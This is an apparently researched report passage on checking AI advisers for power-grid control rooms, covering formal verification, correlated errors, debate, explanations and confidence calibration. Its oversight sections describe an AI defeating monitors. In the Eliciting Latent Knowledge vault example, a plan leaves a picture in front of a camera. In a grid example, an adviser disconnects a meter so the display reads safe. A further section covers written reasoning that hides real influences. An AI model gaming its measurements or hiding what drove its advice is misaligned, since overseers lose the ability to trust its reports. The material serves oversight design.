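Simplex treats the adviser as a black box. Another approach is to examine the neural network itself and prove that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node adds up weighted inputs, and in the common type called ReLU it replaces a negative total with zero. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1, one node *h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1), and the output *y* = *x* − *h*. Suppose that *y* must never exceed 0.6. Tests at *x* = 0, 0.25 and 1 give 0, 0.25 and 0, so the limit looks far away. A solver instead considers the two things the node can do:

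- If 2*x* − 1 is negative, then *h* = 0 and *x* is below 0.5, so *y* = *x* is also below 0.5.
- Otherwise *h* = 2*x* − 1 and *x* is at least 0.5, so *y* = 1 − *x*, which is at most 0.5.

The output never exceeds 0.5, so the solver has proved the limit of 0.6 for every possible input. The largest output in the three tests was only half the true maximum. If the limit were 0.4, the solver would return a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.5.

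Every extra node can double the number of cases, so 300 nodes can produce up to 2^300, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that avoids checking most of them. The solver searches for an input that breaks the rule, and it lets nodes temporarily have impossible values while it repairs them one by one. It splits a node into two cases only after repairing that node five times. After it had split about 10% of the nodes, the rest often needed no splitting.

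They applied the solver to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up each manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks of 300 nodes each, which together take less than 3 megabytes. Each network uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to recommend a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or to indicate that there is no conflict. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests can't rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

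The solver proved that 42 of the networks never report "no conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours in total, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice did not match the original table. Simulations had already shown that discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

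### Proofs for power systems

In power systems, most of this work concerns *optimal power flow*, the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits. A neural network can approximate the answer much faster than an ordinary solver. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) were the first to calculate guaranteed worst cases for these networks. These were up to ten times as bad as the worst cases found by conventional testing. They occurred at the edges of the training input range, and training a network on a wider range of inputs than it needed to handle made them less severe.

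By 2025, researchers had applied the method to grids of 793 buses and networks with three layers of 250 nodes. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used a tool that starts with quick, loose bounds. In the tiny network above, *x* is at most 1 and *h* is at least 0, so *y* is at most 1. That bound is true but too loose to prove the limit of 0.6, so the tool would then split the cases. The researchers used the quick bounds during training to penalise networks with bad worst cases, and ran the slower, tighter analysis after training.

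The training reduced the violations but did not eliminate them. In the networks that predict generator settings, it cut the worst violation of generators' power limits by at least 55%. The worst violation of their voltage limits fell to zero on one grid and to at most 0.1 per unit on the others. That is 10% of nominal voltage, which is a lot when the permitted range is often only 5% either side of nominal. Engineers know the worst case for a network "verified" in this sense, but they may still find it unacceptable.

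These proofs also cover a narrow set of conditions. The networks take only the demand at each bus as input, so a proof holds for one grid layout. The tests covered demand between 60% and 100% of nominal. After a line trips, the operator would need a network and a proof for the new layout. Language models, with billions of parameters, are far too large for these methods.

A company can instead certify each answer as it arrives. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) train two networks together. One outputs generator settings, and the other outputs a lower bound on the cost of any valid settings. If the settings cost €102,000 and the bound is €100,000, they are at most 2% more expensive than the cheapest valid settings, even though nobody has calculated those. If the gap is larger than the user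 allows, an ordinary solver takes over.

They report that such networks can have an average gap below 1% but a worst case above 100%, so checking each answer is valuable. On a model of the European grid with 9,241 buses, their method was more than 1,000 times as fast as the ordinary solver, with a guaranteed gap of 2%. However, the certificate covers only cost. Their model uses linear equations and lets lines exceed their ratings at a high penalty price, so an approved answer could still overload a line. It would also need a separate N-1 check.

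### What a proof leaves open

Suppose engineers prove that an adviser never recommends a split that would leave a line above its rating whenever demand is between 60% and 100% of nominal. Even if the proof is correct, the recommended split can still overload a line in several ways.

The input may be wrong, for example if the state estimate shows an open switch as closed. The proof then holds for the grid in the data but not for the real one. Engineers can partly address this by proving that the advice stays the same when the inputs change slightly. Katz and colleagues tried this at five input points. At one, the advice could change when the inputs moved by 0.05 on the network's scale, but not when they moved by 0.025. At another, the advice stayed the same for changes of up to 0.1, but the proof took four hours, far too long for an emergency. Such a proof covers small meter errors but not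 a wrong switch position. It also doesn't show that the advice is right, since an adviser can give the same bad advice throughout the range.

The rule may also be incomplete. The one above doesn't mention voltage, so it would allow a split that keeps every line within its rating but causes dangerously low voltage. A rule may also require the wrong thing. Katz and colleagues tested whether "no conflict" could ever be the worst-ranked advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower, and found that it could in 35 networks. They later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

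Even a complete set of rules for the adviser doesn't cover what happens after someone follows its advice. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the advice avoids collisions, and left that for future work. Their solver also uses rounded arithmetic, so its results are not strictly guaranteed.

A proof made in advance can rule out some bad advice, and a monitor with fixed limits can detect when the grid has left the conditions that the proof assumed. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, find little integration of proofs and monitors in any of the four fields they surveyed, including power systems.

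### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI can review advice that is too complex for a proof and too unusual for a fixed limit. Its review is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that gave the advice.

Suppose two models are each wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the second model is also wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of cases, which is 12 times as often. The table assumes that the models always agree when both are right or both are wrong.

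| | Independent errors | Second model errs in 60% of the first one's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 93% |
| Only one wrong | 9.5% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 3% |
| Advice is right when both agree | 99.7% | 96.9% |

Agreement between the models is enough for a late busbar split, which requires 99.5%, only if their errors are independent. If they share errors, it is enough only for an early split, which requires 95%. Models with shared errors also disagree less often, so they would seem more dependable to an operator.

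*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This is a different quantity from the 60% in the table. It matters because two models that are wrong in different ways will disagree, which alerts the operator. If only 60% of the shared failures in the example led to the same wrong advice, advice that both models agreed on would be right 98.1% of the time, which is still not enough for a late split.

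Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors, but that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. In their tests, language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

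These studies did not involve grid emergencies, so a utility should measure the overlap itself by running both models on the same 600 simulated cases. If each has a 5% error rate, the adviser will make about 30 mistakes, and an independent reviewer would also be wrong in one or two of those cases. A reviewer that was wrong in 18 of them would have the 60% overlap in the example. A reviewer that uses a different method and different data, such as an optimiser that works from the neighbouring company's measurements, will probably share fewer of the adviser's mistakes than a second language model that uses the same state estimate.

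### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. The idea is that one model may easily expose a false claim by the other that the judge would struggle to notice.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters could quote passages, and a tool checked whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debaters' help. When weaker language models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

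Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate beat a set-up in which a single AI argued for an answer that might be wrong. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but on other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed.

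Operators often lack information that an adviser has, so these results are moderately encouraging. But the judges had genuine quotations to rely on. In a control room, the equivalent would be a meter reading or a simulator result that the operator can open directly. If one model predicts that the split will overload a second line, it should have to identify the line and the contingency so that the operator can run that one case.

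Debate can't expose an error that both models share. If both read the same wrong switch position, they may argue about the best action for the wrong grid configuration. Four minutes also leaves operators little time to read the arguments. Debate would be more useful before an emergency, when engineers decide which actions to approve.

### Good readings from a bad state

All these checks rely on measurements, and a plan can affect the measurements as well as the grid. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The AI searches for plans after which a camera will still show the diamond. One such plan is to let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

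To predict the camera image correctly, the AI's model of the world has to represent the theft. The information is therefore somewhere inside the AI, and the problem is how to get it to the person watching the screen.

A similar failure could happen on the grid without a thief or any intention to deceive. Suppose an adviser searches for plans that bring the displayed load on a line below 100%. One plan disconnects the line's meter. The state estimator then fills the gap with a value calculated from a faulty model, and the screen shows 94% when the actual load is 108%.

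An obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, a second network that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but this training can't ensure that its answers are true. People would train it on cases in which they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that gives the true answer and one that predicts what a person would believe give the same answers. Their answers differ only when the person is fooled.

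Christiano, Cotra and Xu go through several ways to favour the truthful reporter, and look for a case in which each would fail:

- People can label harder cases with more time, more sensors and help from other AI systems. This catches more deceptive plans, but there may still be some that fool even the best-equipped people.
- Training can penalise reporters that are complicated or slow, on the theory that looking up a fact is easier than simulating a person. But if the AI represents the world very differently from people, translating its representation may be the harder task.
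- Engineers can ask many related questions and check that the answers are consistent. But the beliefs of a person who has been fooled can be consistent too.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried a version of the consistency idea on language models. They searched a model's internal activity for a pattern that gives opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. On average, this method answered questions slightly more accurately than asking the model directly. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) object that many patterns unrelated to truth pass the same test, so the method may find whichever pattern is most prominent.

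The Alignment Research Center looks for a method that works even in the worst case, and a remedy that fails there may still work on most real systems. A utility also has an advantage over the owner of the vault, because it can choose where to measure. Power that enters one end of a line leaves at the other, apart from small losses, so a meter at the far end, ideally one that belongs to another company, gives a reading that the plan is unlikely to affect. The operator can check whether a plan disconnects or changes any meter needed to judge whether it worked. If it does, the operator should find another reading before approving the plan, or cut load instead.

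## Reading the adviser's explanation

The simulator tests the busbar split between minutes 5 and 7 of the overload. If those runs start automatically, the operator has two minutes to read the adviser's explanation of its proposal. That is enough time to look up a few facts but not to study an argument, so the explanation's value depends on what it helps the operator check in those two minutes.

### Five explanations of one busbar split

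*Feature attributions* show how much each input contributed to the output. Suppose the adviser is a neural network that scores every possible action, and that this split usually scores 0.20 but now scores 0.70. The display might attribute 0.30 of the increase to the load on the overloaded line, 0.15 to the loss of its neighbour and 0.05 to high wind output. The operator can compare all three inputs with the meters in well under two minutes, and may find that one is wrong. But the figures don't show whether the line will settle at 94%, and a harmful split could have the same attributions.

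*Nearest past cases* are earlier situations that resemble the present one. The display might list three evenings when operators split the same busbar and the line settled at 91%, 95% and 96% of its rating. If those loads were measured, they are evidence from the real grid rather than the adviser's model. The operator must still look for a difference that matters, such as a nearby line that was in service on all three evenings but is now out for repair. The display should list such differences, because an operator can't compare whole network states in two minutes. It should also include the most similar case in which the split failed, if there is one.

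A contrast explains why the adviser rejected another option. For example, the adviser might say that splitting the busbar at the next substation would leave the line at 103%. The operator can confirm this in the simulator, but doing so doesn't show that the proposed split is safe. The most useful contrast is with the load cut, since that is what the operator will do if the split looks doubtful.

The adviser might also cite a paragraph in the company's operating instructions that permits the split if a certain transformer is in service and nobody is working in the substation. The operator can read the paragraph and check both conditions, perhaps with one phone call. This is probably the easiest of the five to check. It shows that the company has approved the split for these conditions, but it doesn't show that the line will settle at 94%.

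Finally, a language model can write out its reasoning: "Splitting the busbar sends more power along the northern route, which has spare capacity, so the overloaded line drops to 94%." This will sound right to anyone who knows the substation, whether or not it is true. Operators can check the explanation if the model adds that the northern line is at 61% of its rating now and will rise to 83%, or to 97% after the worst single loss. They can read the first figure on a meter, and the other two should match the simulator's report.

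### Why an explanation has to be checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the recommendation. In its main example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze, which can take a long search. If the AI draws the path, the person can quickly trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

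Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which often doesn't help the reader check it. For example, an AI might call a film review positive and highlight the praise that led it to that answer, but the reader would still have to read the rest to find out that the reviewer ended up disliking the film. Feature attributions for the busbar split have the same weakness. Citing the procedure is more like answering a factual question and highlighting the sentence in a trusted source that contains the answer.

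Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They look for *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. In 21 cases, the explanation did not allow verification and the team did not reach complementary performance. In five cases, the explanation did allow it and the team succeeded. In the other three, the team succeeded without verification, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

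A flaw in the explanation doesn't always mean the advice is wrong. The adviser's text might name the wrong northern line even though the split would work, and an operator who noticed the error might reject the split and cut load unnecessarily. A wrong recommendation can also have a plausible explanation. If the state estimate shows an open switch as closed, every step of the reasoning may follow from the data.

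It is harder to verify that an answer is the best one than that it works. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI names the nearest exit and draws the path to it. They expect this explanation to help little, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two exits. They have not tested this prediction. The operator's task is easier because the split only has to be safe and better than the load cut.

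If people could check every answer perfectly, even a poor adviser would do no harm. In another of the paper's examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 10% of the time. The person can always tell when the AI is right and otherwise solves the problem alone, so accuracy rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Nobody can check a busbar split that well in two minutes, so the adviser's accuracy still matters.

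### Experiments with explanations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. They selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each might correct the other. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

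The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people did slightly better with the explanation even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

These effects may not cancel out on a power grid. Suppose an explanation makes operators accept 5 percentage points more of the right advice and 5 points more of the wrong advice, from an adviser that is right 98% of the time. For a late split, where a wrong action has a loss of 200 and a load cut a loss of 1, the expected loss changes by

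0.02 × 0.05 × (200 − 1) − 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 = +0.15.

For an early split, a wrong action loses about 20 on average, and the same shift reduces the expected loss by 0.03. A persuasive explanation can therefore be useful at minute 6 and harmful at minute 9.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either choose first and then have the chance to change their answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows which ingredient participants chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

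| | Chose correctly | Followed the AI | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Made to think first | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | – | 51% |

The three methods worked about equally well. Making people think first hardly changed their accuracy over all cases, including those where the AI was right: it was 57% with these methods and 56% without them. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong advice. A company therefore shouldn't choose an explanation just because operators like it.

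Even 48% would be far too high for a late split. If the adviser is wrong in 2% of cases, the wrong splits alone would have an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.48 × 200 = 1.92, compared with 1 for cutting load immediately. Trained operators would probably do better than online workers judging meals. A compulsory 30-second wait would also take a quarter of the two minutes. Asking operators to choose first may take less time, because they can do it while the adviser is still calculating.

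*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people decide whether to check an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. Five studies tested this with 731 participants, who had to find the right one of four exits from a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. In mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, they accepted wrong answers about as often as participants who saw no path. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, which took much more effort to solve alone, the highlighted path made them accept fewer wrong answers.

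In the later studies, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check, for example when the AI highlighted the path instead of listing its moves in words. They also accepted fewer when a right answer earned more money. For the busbar split, this favours showing the predicted flows on the network diagram over describing them in a paragraph.

When the AI was wrong about a maze, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. Operators in a control room would see no such sign if the AI proposed a split based on a wrong switch position.

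All three experiments tested members of the public on tasks without an emergency, and treated accepting any wrong answer as over-reliance. Fok and Weld object that this judges a decision by its outcome, which the person could not have known. They would ask whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person knew. A utility should likewise judge its operators by the rule they had to apply. The rule requires 95% reliability for an early split, so an operator who follows 98%-reliable advice has decided correctly even if the split fails. Following the same advice on a late split is a mistake, even if the split works, because 98% is not reliable enough under the rule.

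### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a bigger change, which he calls *evaluative AI*. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision-support tools work like Bluster, and Miller wants them to work more like Prudence.

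Miller is mainly concerned that a recommendation can make people fixate on one option. A contrastive explanation may make this worse, since it gives only the evidence for the recommended option and against the others. He draws on research by Klein and others, which found that experienced people use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. An evaluative tool would support the search for evidence and might also help to narrow the options, but it would leave the choice to the person.

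The operator might select the busbar split for the overloaded line. In its favour, the tool would show that the line drops to 94% and no customer loses power. Against it, the tool would show that the northern line would reach 97% after the worst single loss, which leaves little room for error. If the operator then selected the load cut, the tool would show that it reliably relieves the line but cuts 150 MW of supply to customers. The operator could compare figures from both lists with the simulator's report.

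When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people at a talk, only three preferred Bluster. Their preference is weak evidence, because participants in the meal experiment preferred designs that served them badly when the AI was wrong. Direct tests of the idea have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people were more accurate and relied less on the AI when it gave evidence for and against each hypothesis than when it gave a recommendation, although they also ignored correct advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, and its participants engaged only superficially with the evidence, which limits how much listing both sides can help.

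### TenneT's GridOptions tool

GridOptions applies this idea in a working control room. Every evening, TenneT's operators check whether the Dutch grid will stay within its limits the next day. Viebahn and colleagues designed the tool for this task and for planning within the day, not for emergencies, and considered a wait of about an hour for results acceptable. The tool uses TenneT's operational grid models and forecasts of generation and demand for each time step. The first version covered nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where many solar parks want to connect. The tool considers only changes to the connections inside substations, so it doesn't propose load cuts or changes in generation.

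The search has five steps:

1. The software uses the DC method to calculate the flows for every permitted layout at every time step, with all equipment in service and after each single loss. A layout may have at most three open busbar couplers, the switches that split a busbar.
2. It keeps the layouts that stay within limits for the longest periods, and makes sure that every time step has several to choose from.
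3. It combines these layouts into strategies for the whole day. High loads, open couplers and switching all have a cost, and the software finds the sequence with the lowest total. It repeats this with many different sets of weights.
4. It groups the strategies by the substations they affect and selects a few from each group, which usually leaves 20 to 30.
5. It runs a full AC contingency analysis on these strategies in the simulator that the control room already uses.

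Different weights in the third step produce different options. In a simplified example, one strategy keeps the same layout all day and has a peak load of 98%, while another switches twice and has a peak of 90%. If each percentage point of peak load adds 1 to the penalty and each switching action adds 3, the totals are 98 and 90 + 6 = 96, so the second strategy is better. If each switching action adds 5, the second total rises to 100 and the first strategy is better. GridOptions can show operators both strategies and let them decide how much switching is worthwhile.

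The main display is a table of strategies. For each strategy and time step, it shows the highest load with all equipment in service, the highest load after the loss of any one piece of equipment, how many substations the operator has to change and how many couplers are open. These measures come from a simulator the operators already know. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds. The table includes the default strategy of keeping all couplers closed, which operators prefer when it is feasible. They can also open the detailed results for any hour and a drawing of each substation that shows the changed switches.

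The first deployment gives operators a fixed shortlist of strategies rather than a new list every day. The search takes a lot of computing time, and Viebahn and colleagues were concerned that daily sets of unfamiliar strategies would overload operators, who have to understand each strategy thoroughly before using it. Engineers run the search on historical days and update the shortlist perhaps once a month, after going through the new strategies with the operators. Each day, the software only recalculates the results for the strategies on the list. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple strategies often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%, but they left a detailed analysis over many days for later work.

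In Viebahn and colleagues' user study, operators looked first at the default strategy, then at the overloaded equipment, then at the alternatives. They sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches a strategy involved. The three operators who worked freely with the tool rated its usability at 91.7 out of 100, but were less positive about how well its parts fitted together. The full group of eight had little familiarity with AI tools and disagreed about how much transparency they needed. They were neutral about relying on AI but positive about its potential to help with their work.

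Leyli-abadi and colleagues classify GridOptions as evaluative AI and write that this approach reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The user study doesn't establish that, because it included no poor advice and no comparison group of operators using a tool that gives a single recommendation.

### Why more options can be worse in an emergency

If an operator needs 20 seconds to read the evidence about one option, reading the evidence about 25 takes more than eight minutes. The operator has two minutes, which is enough for six options and leaves no time to verify the figures. Miller himself recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions in which people have time to explore the options. The decision about the overloaded line is infrequent, but the operator doesn't have that time.

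TenneT's operators seem to work in a similar way. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes two control-room sessions in which senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. A day ahead, forecasts are uncertain and operators have time, so it makes sense to explore several scenarios without committing to a plan. Within the day, they want a set of plans they can adopt as conditions change. In real time, they know the problem and need one plan quickly.

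For an unplanned outage, Koster and colleagues propose that the operator first restrict the search, for example to one region and less than five minutes of calculation. The AI then returns results with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses a plan. They have not yet tested this design in an emergency. For the overloaded line, even a four-minute search would use up all the time for checking.

A company can keep most of the benefit by comparing the options beforehand. Engineers and operators could study 25 strategies the evening before and approve two or three for each likely outage. During the emergency, the display would show only the best approved split next to the load cut. The operator could still see the evidence against the split and would need less than a minute to read both options.

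### Written reasoning and the real cause of the advice

An AI adviser's explanation may be clear and correct but leave out what led to the recommendation. Suppose the shift log contains an old note: "We normally split this busbar when the line is overloaded." A transformer has since gone out of service, so the note no longer applies. The adviser recommends the split because of the note, but its explanation mentions only spare capacity on the northern route, so an operator who reads it won't learn about the note.

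An AI adviser's written reasoning is part of the model's output, not a record of its internal calculations, so it can omit things that influenced the answer. Training mainly rewards good answers, and the reasoning can lead to one without being complete. An explanation that does reflect the real process is called *faithful*.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. These models are now old and the questions had nothing to do with power grids, but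 the old note in the shift log is the same kind of influence as the hints.

If the adviser behaved like Claude in that test, reading its reasoning would tell the operator little about hidden influences. Suppose that 10% of recommendations depend on an outdated note, and that the reasoning mentions the note in a quarter of those cases. When the operator reads a text that mentions no such note, the probability that the recommendation depends on one is still

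0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%.

The text is more useful when it does mention the note, because the operator then has a specific reason to doubt the advice.

Newer models are not necessarily easier to read. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability, which is how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, fell in GPT-6 Astra. A utility should therefore test faithfulness again whenever it changes the language model in its adviser. Engineers can run the same simulated emergency with and without a misleading note in the shift log, then check whether the note changes the advice and whether the explanation mentions it.

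Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. If the explanation gives the northern line's predicted load as 83% of its rating, the operator can compare that figure with the simulator's result, however the model arrived at it. This works as long as the explanation covers everything that matters. An unfaithful explanation may lead the operator to check the northern line, which is fine, and overlook the missing transformer. The operator should therefore run the same standard checks every time, not only those the explanation suggests.

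### Tools for the people who build the adviser

Faithfulness matters more to the engineers who develop and approve the adviser, because they need to know whether it will work in situations they haven't tested. Fok and Weld suggest that explanations may be more useful for this purpose than for individual decisions. For example, if an explanation shows that a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, its developers have found a fault that could affect many patients. Similarly, an engineer with a week and 600 simulated overloads could use feature attributions to discover that the adviser relies heavily on the time of day. An operator looking at a single attribution display would be unlikely to notice that pattern.

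Interpretability tools, which examine a neural network's internal activity, are also better suited to engineers than to operators on shift for now. There seems to be no published trial of grid operators using them during a shift. They would not apply to the search in the first version of GridOptions, which uses flow calculations, random weights and a shortest-path method rather than a neural network. If engineers find a sign of unreliable advice inside a network, they could turn it into a simple warning on the operator's screen, but they would first have to test how often the warning is right.

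## Reading the adviser's confidence

The adviser might display "95%" beside the proposed busbar split. An operator with only two minutes to read can take that in within a second, but the figure is useful only if the operator knows what it refers to and how accurate such figures have been.

### What "95%" can refer to

The figure may express confidence in a forecast, for example that demand in the area will stay within 3% of its present level for the next half hour. It may express confidence that the split will bring the line below its rating without causing a new violation. Or it may express confidence that the split is the best of the actions the adviser compared.

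High confidence in a forecast, in an action's success or in the choice of action doesn't carry over to the others. The adviser can be nearly certain of its demand forecast, and splitting a busbar can still fail because of a wrong switch position. If splitting either of two busbars has a 97% chance of working, the adviser may be only 50% confident that it has picked the better one, but either is good enough for an early split. On a worse day, the split might have a 40% chance of working and every other switching action at most 5%. The adviser could then be almost certain that the split is the best switching action, although it will probably fail.

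To apply the rule for following advice unchecked, the operator needs the probability that the recommended action will work. A neural network that scores actions against each other often gives a figure for how that action compares with the others instead.

A better forecast may not lead to a better decision. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, used AI weather forecasts to predict which American counties would lose power, and so where utilities should send repair crews. Adding data on soil, trees and snow improved the skill of day-ahead predictions by 17.5%, but made no statistically significant difference to the share of outages that fell in counties with crews.

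### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often its advice proves right. To measure it, engineers group past recommendations by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. If 170 of 200 recommendations made with 95% confidence were right, the adviser was right 85% of the time and is overconfident by 10 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the true rate is probably between about 79% and 89%.

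Those 10 points matter for an early split, which requires 95% confidence. An operator who believed the display would follow the advice unchecked and face an expected loss of 0.15 × 20 = 3, compared with a loss of 1 from cutting load.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) combines the groups into one number:

ECE = sum over all groups of (cases in the group / all cases) × |share right − average stated confidence|

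| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 170 (85%) | 10 points |
| 80% | 200 | 164 (82%) | 2 points |
| 60% | 100 | 66 (66%) | 6 points |

Here the ECE is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 6 points. That is less than the gap in the top group, which contains the advice operators are most likely to follow, so a company should look at that group separately.

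The ECE also depends on how engineers group the recommendations, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. If all 500 recommendations are in one group, the average confidence is 82% and 80% are right, so the ECE falls to 2 points because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Very small groups inflate the ECE. In a group of ten recommendations stated at 95% confidence, the share that are right can be 90% or 100% but not 95%, so even a perfectly calibrated adviser will show a gap of at least 5 points.

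Even a well-calibrated adviser may give the operator no hint about which advice to doubt. For example, one that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has an ECE of zero. The *Brier score*, the average of (stated confidence − outcome)², takes this into account. The outcome is 1 for right advice and 0 for wrong advice, and a lower score is better. The adviser that always states 80% scores 0.16. Another that is also right 80% of the time, but accurately states 95% for half of its advice and 65% for the rest, scores about 0.14.

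### Where the figure comes from

One way to get a confidence figure is to train several models on different samples of the data and see how often they agree. If nine out of ten predict that the split will work, the display might show 90%. But models that share an error will agree on it. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) similarly points out that running even an unlimited number of forecasts would not remove the errors built into a weather model.

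Engineers can also put the same question to one language model many times and count how often it gives the same answer. This shows how consistent the model is, but not whether it is correct. If the data contain a wrong switch position, the model may recommend the same bad split 20 times out of 20. Repeating the question also takes time. The assistant for the Greek grid typically needed 1.9 seconds per answer, so 20 answers in a row would take 38 seconds.

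The quickest method is to ask the language model how confident it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. For example, when guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence, but the actual probability of being right was under 10%. Emergencies are likely to be among an adviser's harder cases, so its stated confidence may be too high in an emergency even if it is accurate on average for routine advice.

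Some newer models do better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a person with internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the more recent models, so a company can't assume that an update will improve calibration.

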